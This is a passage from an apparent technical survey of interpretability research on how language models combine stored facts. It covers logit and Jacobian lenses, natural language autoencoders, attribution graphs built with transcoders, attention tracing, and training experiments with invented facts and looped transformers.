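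The readings are also noisy, and at some positions the top words make no apparent sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the cause is the averaging, concepts without one-word names, or their own failure to recognise something real. Errors in a direction matter more for swaps than for readings, because a swap adds them to the model's computation.

In roughly the first third of the network, the lens shows almost nothing useful. There may be no concepts there, or they may be in a form the lens can't read. Biran and colleagues' experiments with Patchscopes hint at the second possibility, since they found intermediate concepts about a fifth of the way through an older model. But Patchscopes lets a model continue processing the vector it describes, so the model may have completed a step that it had not yet reached in the original run.

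Even a perfect list of concepts would leave out how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether the model was counting a spider's legs or had read about eight spiders.

An outside reviewer, whom Anthropic asked to comment on the work, distinguished finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that computes them. The Jacobian lens finds variables. It can show that a model holds "spider" in its middle layers, and a swap can show that the model's answer depends on that concept. Neither method shows which attention heads and neurons turned "spins webs" into "spider", or "spider" into the answer, 8.

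### Translating activity into sentences

Another method avoids the one-word limit by describing a vector in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a vector $h$ from inside the original model and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training makes the difference between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

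$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\,\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\,\right]}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average vector $\bar{h}$. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

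This objective does not require the description to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cheese" for every vector about Tesla, and the reconstructor learned to turn "cheese" back into a vector about Tesla. The reconstruction could be excellent even though the description would be useless to a person.

To discourage such private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as their reconstruction scores rose.

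*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests what happens when these first summaries are wrong. The experimenters trained two systems on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had Claude put false statements in the summaries for one of them. After training, that system scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible when Claude checked them against the original text.

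The normal system was not reliable either. The share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% before the training for reconstruction to 7.6% by the end. The scores may have been high partly because the descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when everything else was wrong. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which dealt with that last word, scored 0.67.

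This was a small model with a small training set, and Anthropic's own systems do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details were. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Claims that recur at several nearby word positions are more likely to be true.

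Researchers can also edit a description to test whether it has any connection to what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words, and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activity. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

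So the descriptions can capture something that affects the output, but a plausible description may still be wrong about the model's reasoning, because the verbalizer is a full language model with its own stored knowledge. Given a vector that identifies Tesla and a request for an element, the verbalizer might recall the number 86 itself and include it in the description, even if the original model never recalled it.

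Each description also covers only one vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot currently show how representations combine across layers. A description that correctly mentioned Tesla, 86 and radon would not show whether the model had used the number to find the element.

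## Tracing the operation that joins the facts

To show how a model gets from one concept to the next, researchers have to trace the connections between them. The main method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, sets out the method. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

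### Replacing the feedforward blocks

Many of the model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for such a diagram. A likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to produce the same outputs as the feedforward blocks when given the same inputs. The transcoder has far more units than a block has neurons, but training penalises it for using more than a few at a time. As a result, many of the units represent something recognisable, such as Texas or the word "digital". These units are the features in the graph.

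In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $a^\ell$ lists how active each of that layer's features is. The function $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. The sum $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's approximation of the block's output, and training minimizes the difference between the two. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical word position. Researchers label a feature mainly by examining the passages that activate it most strongly.

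Putting the transcoder in place of every feedforward block gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. (The test left out easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.)

To study one prompt, researchers run the original model on it and record the difference between each block's real output and the copy's imitation. They correct the copy by adding each difference back as a fixed error term, and they freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the vectors. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

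### Drawing the graph

With these parts frozen, the direct influences on a feature simply add up:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad u_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The edge $A_{s \to t}$ is the influence of a source $s$ on a target feature $t$. It equals the source's activity, $a_s$, times a fixed weight, $w_{s \to t}$. If "Texas" had an activity of 4 and each unit of it added 0.5 to "say Austin", the edge between them would be 2. The total of the edges into a target, $u_t$, determines whether it becomes active. In an ordinary network, there is no single correct way to divide the credit among inputs because the effect of each depends on the others, but freezing removes this dependence.

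The sources include features, the words of the prompt, and error terms. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path cannot be traced back past one.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Researchers prune it by removing the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group features by hand. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for this answer, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

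The organisation is fictional, so its acronym is a small example of a new output. In the graph, each word activates features for its first letter. "Digital" and "Analytics" together feed a "say DA_" group, which feeds "say DAG". The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity in the original model. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected from the graph.

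### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example for stored facts is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". This is a two-hop question, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found two chains that meet in the graph. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. In the other, the word "capital" activates a group of features they call "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name any capital. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both activate "say Austin". The graph also has an edge directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Haiku apparently uses the two-step route and this shortcut at the same time.

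To check this, the researchers suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself, setting that group's features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

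They also replaced Texas with California, using features from a second prompt about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, the model answered the Dallas question with "Sacramento". Replacements that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, possibly because they fit the mechanism less naturally.

The swap shows that the two-step route can override the shortcut, but it doesn't show how much each route contributes when the model runs without intervention. The researchers chose how strongly to activate "California", and a strong enough activation could make a normally minor route determine the output.

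Swapping a spider for an ant with the Jacobian lens had a similar effect, so changing the answer does not require the graph. The graph adds an account of how the model reached the state, what else it needed, and where it combined the two. That account is a candidate description of the operation that joined the facts.

In the graph, the operation resembles two sets of influences on the answer. One raises the scores of things connected with Texas, the other raises the scores of capitals, and Austin scores well on both. This is a little different from how a person might describe the operation, as finding the state and then looking up its capital. The suppression results are consistent with two sets of influences, since removing one set left answers that satisfied only the other.

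The 18-layer model showed the same pattern when asked a simpler question about which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features for "sport" raised the scores of basketball, football and other sports, while features for Jordan raised basketball's score and lowered football's.

The graph shows much less about the facts themselves. An edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" shows that the first feature promotes the second, but the knowledge behind that link is in the transcoder's weights, which only approximate what the model's own weights do. Barez and colleagues describe an alternative, the sparse mixture of linear transforms, whose units are operations instead of features. It replaces a feedforward block with a set of learned transformations, such as a rotation that represents addition, and uses only a few at a time. This could suit arithmetic better than a long list of features for particular numbers.

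### How much the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They say that even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the reason is that the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly. The one for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the effect on a graph. The completeness score is the share of influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features or words rather than error terms, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. One sample graph scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 for replacement.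 The shares multiply along a path, so if features supplied 80% of the influence at every step, only 64% would remain after two steps.

These scores are for unpruned graphs, and a graph pruned enough to be readable explains less. With default pruning, another acronym graph had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a version with 236 nodes scored 0.87.

Errors can also fall in the part of the computation that researchers most want to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling, it refused, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

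Even a small error would not guarantee a correct account. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph that used a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two concepts kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder compressed the repeated "Copenhagen" features into the first layer. Its graph was easier to follow, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, but it no longer showed the two concepts reinforcing each other. If they do reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong about how the two pieces of knowledge interact.

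Tests on the original model moderately support the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another with how much the second changed when they ablated the first. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, the results were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers.

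The intervention experiments are also not fully independent of the graph. Researchers apply a change up to a chosen layer and block its knock-on effects before that point, so the effects on features in those earlier layers have to match the graph. They also usually try several cut-off layers and report the one with the largest effect. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

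### Why attention looks where it does

Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what information moved between words but not why it moved. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model selected which earlier word to copy.

A multiple-choice question is a more serious case. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The original graph showed that "B" came from the letter B in the prompt, but left out the step that used stored knowledge, recognising 1945 as the right year.

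Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. If each position's vector is approximately a sum of features, an attention head's score for a pair of positions splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score}(q,k) \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j)$$

Position $q$ is the one receiving information, and position $k$ is one it might receive information from. The $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of the features at the two positions, the $v$ terms are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. The full sum also has bias and error terms. Kamath and colleagues combine this sum with each head's contribution to each edge.

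For some outputs, attention carries out the operation that researchers want to explain. Haiku correctly gives "grand" (large) as the French opposite of "petit" (small). The first graphs showed "small" features leading to "large" features but did not explain the reversal. Using the extended method, Kamath and colleagues traced it to a limited set of attention heads, which were responding partly to "opposite" features. When they suppressed those features, the model predicted "petit" or French synonyms for it instead.

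On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. This feature seems to arise from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but because of error terms, the analysis couldn't show how information from the question reached 1945.

When a model was asked whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads responded when the fruit and the colour matched and others when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

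The extension has drawbacks. To track the heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which learn features that rebuild the residual stream. This makes the influences passing through feedforward blocks nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied. The attention a position receives also depends on the scores at other positions, and researchers still have to look by hand for the reasons a head ignored the alternatives.

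Others have tried to make attention easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with thousands of simpler units, only a few of which are active at once. The research group OpenMOSS combined these units with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a new version of the Dallas graph that includes attention units as nodes, and a public tool that makes such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

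*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training it further so that each head attends to fewer words. Across ten graphs, 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the influence that passed through attention than in the ordinary GPT-2. A model altered this way may be easier to explain partly because it no longer works quite like the original.

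### Repeating the method on open models

In May 2025, Anthropic released code for making attribution graphs on open models. Researchers from five organisations reported in a joint account, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that several groups had independently rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. The models they studied were small, such as Google's Gemma-2-2B, and the behaviours were often simpler than Haiku's. In many cases, error terms were too common for researchers to trace the important steps.

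The graphs are called "execution traces" in the joint account because each one covers a single prompt. A graph can show how a model connected Dallas to Austin, but not directly how it stores facts about states and capitals in general. Researchers would have to compare or merge many graphs to learn that, which is difficult when the features are very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

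Better transcoders have only gradually reduced the missing part. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. When every layer could use the same number of features, an average of 27.6% of the variation in the feedforward outputs remained unexplained, with more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder use more of its features in difficult layers reduced the average to 27.1% and the figures for layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Graphs made with this version also had higher completeness and replacement scores.

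Measurements on Qwen3-8B suggest that middle layers are harder to reconstruct than the rest, which makes combined knowledge harder to study because intermediate concepts often appear in those layers. Barez and colleagues, however, say that middle layers are often easier to reconstruct.

The compute that cross-layer transcoders require is another obstacle. Their number of weights grows with the square of the model's depth, and Barez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3,800 hours on a high-end H100 chip for Gemma-2-9B. They note that few studies have used these transcoders so far. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need to train a transcoder. It also automates the grouping and labelling that people otherwise do by hand, and its tests include questions about capitals on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

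### Longer and more open outputs

Each graph normally explains the choice of one token, given the words already written. Researchers could make a graph for every token of a limerick, but there is no established way to combine the graphs into an account of the whole poem. The best-known graph of creative writing traces the choice of the last word in a rhyming couplet.

Long texts are also harder for the method to handle, because the number of possible edges rises steeply with the number of words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. The joint account lists graphs for texts of thousands of words or more as an open problem, including whether a few positions would dominate them or the computation would be spread across the whole text.

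For models that write out long reasoning, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what the extra training for reasoning changed. The features in its graphs represent the difference between the reasoning model and its base model, so the graphs leave out what the base model already did. For example, if the base model could already recall that Austin is the capital of Texas, the graph would not show how it recalled the fact.

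Pictures are another kind of open-ended output. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds transcoders and attribution graphs for the image generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which turn noise into a picture over several steps. The graphs show influence moving from the features that process the prompt to those that process the image as the picture takes shape. Interventions on the features were less precise. On the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, interventions guided by the graph still destroyed about a third of the objects whose colour they were meant to correct.

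## What training must contain before facts can be combined

The methods described so far examine finished models whose exact training data is seldom known, so researchers can rarely rule out a memorised answer. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on invented facts. Because they know every sentence in the training data, they can tell whether a correct combination is new or memorised. They can also change the data to find out which parts the model needs.

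### Combining comes long after memorising

Much of this work starts from an experiment in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), by Wang, Yue and colleagues. They invented 2,000 entities and linked each one to others through 20 facts. The model saw only arbitrary symbols, but in English two of the facts might be that Ada's teacher is Bo and that Bo's neighbour is Cy. The training data contained every individual fact and many combined ones, such as "Ada's teacher's neighbour is Cy". The researchers withheld some combinations for testing. They also kept 5% of the individual facts out of all the combinations used in training.

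The model, an eight-layer transformer, fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it got at most 9.2% of the withheld combinations right. Accuracy then climbed slowly and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Accuracy never improved in this way for the 5% of facts that had never appeared in a combination, even after 2 million steps.

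Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. Suppose there are $N$ single facts and $\phi$ combined facts for each of them:

$$N_{\text{mem}} = (1+\phi)N, \qquad N_{\text{gen}} \le 2N$$

A model that memorises everything has to store all the single and combined facts ($N_{\text{mem}}$), while a model that works out the combinations stores only the single facts, at most twice each ($N_{\text{gen}}$). Some facts need two copies because the model looks up the first fact of a combination in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so a fact that serves in both positions must be stored in both places. With 7.2 combined facts per single fact, memorising takes 8.2 units of storage per single fact and combining takes at most 2. Training favours solutions that need less storage, so the model eventually switches from memorising to combining. A higher ratio of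 combined to single facts made the switch come sooner, but more data at the same ratio did not.

This also explains the 5%. Nothing in training rewards the model for storing a second copy of those facts in its upper layers. To check this, Wang and colleagues had the model compare two entities on an attribute such as age, a task that needs no second copy. The model could look up both values at once in its lower layers, and here it did succeed with facts it had seen only on their own.

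Earlier work had found that a transformer can store about two bits of factual information per weight. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested the idea of two copies without looking inside the model, by measuring how much models of different sizes could learn. The results fitted two copies of each fact better than one copy or a memorised list of answers. This isn't conclusive, because their models stored only about 1.6 bits per weight even on single facts. But probes did worse, failing to find the intermediate concept in models whose pattern of right and wrong answers suggested that they were combining facts.

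### The second fact has to have been a second fact before

In *Grokked Transformers*, the facts that the model failed to combine had not appeared in either position in the training combinations. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the second position separately in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* They removed certain facts from the second position in the training combinations but left them in the first. The model then failed every kind of question that needed one of those facts second, while its other answers were unaffected. Facts that came second more often in training also became usable sooner.

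In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason inside an eight-layer model. They sorted their test questions into four sets, according to whether each fact had appeared in any training combination. No test question repeated an exact combination from training.

| First fact seen in combinations | Second fact seen in combinations | Ordinary model | Looped model |
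|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | about 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | almost 0% | 97% |
| No | No | almost 0% | 84% |

(The looped model is a modified design, described below.)

Using the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that the intermediate concept had formed by layer 5. They then took a question whose intermediate concept was, for example, Bo, and patched in the layer-5 vector for Bo from an unrelated fact, such as "Dee's cousin is Bo". If the model represents Bo the same way in every context, the patch shouldn't change its answer. Early in training, the patch usually did change it. Vectors from facts that had appeared in combinations began to preserve the answer at about the time the model learned to answer the first set of questions. Vectors from the other facts did so later, as the model learned the second set. So a consistent representation of the intermediate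 concept seems to be part of what the model needs to combine facts.

Training on single facts isn't enough for the last two sets because it doesn't teach the model's upper layers to look up facts. When the model learns that Bo's neighbour is Cy, its lower layers find Cy and its upper layers only turn that result into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Bo and have to find Cy themselves.

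Zhang and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention to the earlier word in layers 6 to 8. The model still answered most single-fact questions, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero.

Here too, a model could have a readable intermediate concept without being able to combine facts. In Ye and colleagues' model, the logit lens recovered the intermediate concept 92% of the time while the model was still only memorising. The model could do the first lookup but had not yet learned to use the result.

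### A repair that follows from the explanation

If the upper layers lack a skill that the lower layers have, one remedy is to make them share weights. A looped transformer does this with a simple form of the recurrent depth described earlier, running the same layers twice. The difference is easy to write down:

$$\text{ordinary: } f_2(f_1(e, r_1), r_2) \qquad\qquad \text{looped: } f(f(e, r_1), r_2)$$

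Here $e$ is the starting entity, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two relations (such as "teacher" and "neighbour"), and each $f$ looks up one fact. The ordinary model must learn two separate lookups, but the looped model can use the same one twice.

Looping repaired most of the fault (see the last column of the table). The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the looped model, including about 60% on the hardest set, and reports that versions with more layers do better. Looping also changed the representations as expected. In the ordinary model, the layer 5 vector for an intermediate concept had almost no similarity to the vector for the same concept given as input. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. This supports the earlier hypothesis that a form suited to output may not suit input.

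In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) independently found the same contrast between ordinary and looped models. Their ordinary model often identified the intermediate concept even on the questions it got wrong, so it was again failing at the second lookup.

Looping helps a model combine facts only if the training data is suitable. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a looped model on only two combined facts for each single fact, and it correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about facts it had never seen in combinations. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain looped model combines facts imperfectly outside its training distribution.

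Zhang and Chen therefore added a step between the two passes that converts the intermediate concept back into the vector the model uses for that word as input. With this step, the best versions answered almost every question correctly. Zhang and Chen predicted that a version without the conversion would fail. When they tested one, accuracy fell from 99% to 2%, even though the model still identified the intermediate concept at least 99.9% of the time. A prediction confirmed by experiment is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to a failure afterwards, and few accounts of how models combine knowledge have passed such a test.

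The models in these experiments learned only to predict answers, whereas language models learn to predict every word. When Zhang and Chen trained one of their successful designs to predict every word, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, although it could still recall both facts. They traced the decline to the second lookup but don't know what causes it, and the account doesn't explain it either.

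### Invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used English text rather than strings of symbols. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy, and details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Their models learned to answer 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as "When was Y's closest friend born?"

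The researchers then added combined statements to the training text for some of the people, trying nine different mixtures. With the best mixture, accuracy on two-hop questions about these people rose to 76%. For people who had never appeared in a combined statement, accuracy stayed at chance with all nine.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the combined statements were worded. Statements that left out the friend's name, as the questions do, raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%. Statements that named the friend left accuracy at 2% when used alone, perhaps because the model then didn't need to look the friend up.

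The 76% may overstate how well the model combines facts. The researchers tested the model on people they had left out of the final round of question training, but these people had already appeared in combined statements. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a method it could apply to anyone.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports a similar failure in much larger models already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. The experimenters trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on a question that required combining the two facts. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts, and the models did no better than chance on the combined question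 when answering without written reasoning.

Training the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones didn't help. This is what we would expect if Zhang and colleagues are right, because the upper layers must also learn to use the intermediate concept in the form the lower layers produce.

Llama did combine two invented facts when they had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a natural one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes answer who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it got about 20% of such questions right, compared with about 65% when asked for the natural fact directly.

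This result fits the second row of the table. The invented fact came first, and the natural fact about Scala had probably come second in many sentences in the model's original training data.

### Teaching new facts to a model that already knows a lot

Models can sometimes combine facts when the invented fact comes second, too. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt taught new facts to OLMo 7B, an open model. Some facts linked an invented person to a city, and the test question asked which language people in that person's city speak. Others linked a city to an invented person, and the question identified the city only by a landmark. They measured the right answer's rank among about 20 candidates, where 0 is the top and guessing gives about 9.5. The average rank was 0.0 when the new fact came first and 1.8 when it came second. Ranking is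 an easier test than giving the exact answer, but OLMo clearly didn't fail completely on new second facts, as the small models had.

To explain this, Feng and colleagues propose that the model contains "extractive structures". Some components store the new fact, others upstream send them the right query, and others downstream turn the result into an answer. To find the components that store it, they estimated this score for each one:

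$$\mathcal{I}_C = \mathcal{R}[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - \mathcal{R}$$

$\mathcal{R}$ measures how strongly the original model favours the right answer. The score is the improvement from giving component $C$ its new weights, $W'_C$, while leaving the rest of the model as it was before it learned the fact.

The scores linked facts that came first to early and middle layers, and facts that came second to late layers. When Feng and colleagues restored the old weights in the first two-thirds of the network, the average rank for new facts that came first worsened from 0.0 to 8.4, while the rank for those that came second hardly changed. Restoring the last third instead worsened the rank for second facts and hardly affected first facts. OLMo had apparently stored the new facts in both parts of the network, which the small models had not learned to do.

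Feng and colleagues think that a model develops this ability when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If so, the order of the training data should matter. They made up two relations, "dax", which links a person to a city, and "wug", which links a person to an animal. Each city had a matching animal, so everyone who "daxed" Tokyo also "wugged" the tiger. They trained OLMo on both kinds of statement about 80 people, then on only the cities of 20 new people, and tested whether it could infer the new people's animals.

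The model could do this if it had trained on the first group's cities before their animals, or on the two mixed together, but not if all the animals had come first. In that case, it still learned every statement in the training set, but it hadn't yet learned the cities when it trained on the animals, so it could only memorise the animals.

The researchers also moved the learned procedure to another copy of the model. They isolated the change in weights caused by training on the animals after the cities, and added it to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the correct animals for those cities improved from 9.1 to 1.1. The added change also carried over some of the original animals, so the method did not fully separate the procedure from the facts.

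### Why large models can combine natural facts

The best large models answer more than half of the deliberately unusual two-hop questions described earlier. This is consistent with the failures on invented facts, because those failures mostly involve facts that had never appeared in any combination. Most well-known facts have. For example, a sentence about "the singer of 'Imagine' and his wife, Yoko Ono" uses the fact about Lennon's marriage as a second step. A question can therefore be new even though both of its facts have appeared in many other combinations, as in the first row of the table.

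This explanation has the most direct support, from the experiments in which researchers controlled which facts appeared in combinations. It is hard to check on the leading models because their developers don't disclose the training data, as Karmim and colleagues point out. It also can't be the whole explanation, since OLMo could use a new fact as the second fact in a combination without having seen it in one before.

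Model size may also matter. Making the models larger did not remove the failure in Wang and colleagues' experiments, or in Karmim and colleagues' between 124 million and 774 million weights. Those models are tiny by current standards, but even 8 billion weights may not be enough. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models of that size on a trillion tokens. He then gave them a few birth years in the prompt, along with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's birth year. With three years to choose from, the best models scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text. This shows that ordinary training can leave a fairly large model unable to take two simple steps reliably, although the task doesn't test stored knowledge. Larger models also usually train on more text,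 so their better results could come from seeing more combinations of facts.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of facts in the chain, which may be why large models do much worse on three-hop questions.

The mix and order of the training data could also help. Ordinary training text mixes facts with their consequences, and OLMo succeeded when Feng and colleagues did the same. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in training, but his experiments didn't test whether this works.

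None of this fully explains why two invented facts fail to combine, even though a new fact can combine with a natural one in either position. One difference is that the intermediate concept was familiar in the successful cases, such as Scala or Tokyo, whereas Hay was an invented person. A concept may need to appear in many contexts during training before the model represents it in a form that both lookups can use. But familiarity alone can't be enough, because Zhang and colleagues' small model failed on new second facts even when it had learned many other facts involving the intermediate concept.

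Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, offer some evidence that the form of stored knowledge matters. They gave each possible answer to a familiar question an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for places in Europe and "zebra" for places in Asia. They taught models the labels for some places, including Paris, without explaining the rule, and tested whether the models would label Munich "crab". Across 70 kinds of fact and 11 models, the best predictor of success was how well a linear probe could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's activity before it learned the labels. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92.

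It remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recall the facts, how often the places or people occurred in training text, and other factors. A model can therefore recall a fact and still be unable to combine it with others. But they counted how often each name appeared, not how often the facts about it appeared in combinations, so frequent combination in training could still be what makes a fact usable.

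## Planning and originality in written text

The radon question has one right answer, so researchers know which word to explain and how it should change if they successfully swap one concept inside the model for another. When a model writes a limerick about radon, thousands of other limericks would have been just as acceptable, so researchers can't predict which new poem a swap should produce.

It is also unclear where to begin tracing, because an attribution graph normally starts from one token and no single token makes a story original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests tracing back from a direction in the model's activity that represents something broader, such as the decision to refuse a request, but notes that few researchers have tried this.

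Randomness also makes it harder to explain why a model wrote a particular text. A model usually samples each token at random, favoring more likely ones, and each token becomes input for the rest of the text. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different stories, and a story's direction may partly depend on a random choice early on. Researchers can make the model always choose the most likely token, but this removes most of the variety along with the randomness. Otherwise, they have to compare many samples with and without an intervention.

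Rhyming verse avoids some of these problems. The last word of a line has to rhyme, so researchers know where to look, but the model still chooses the rhyme and the words before it.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

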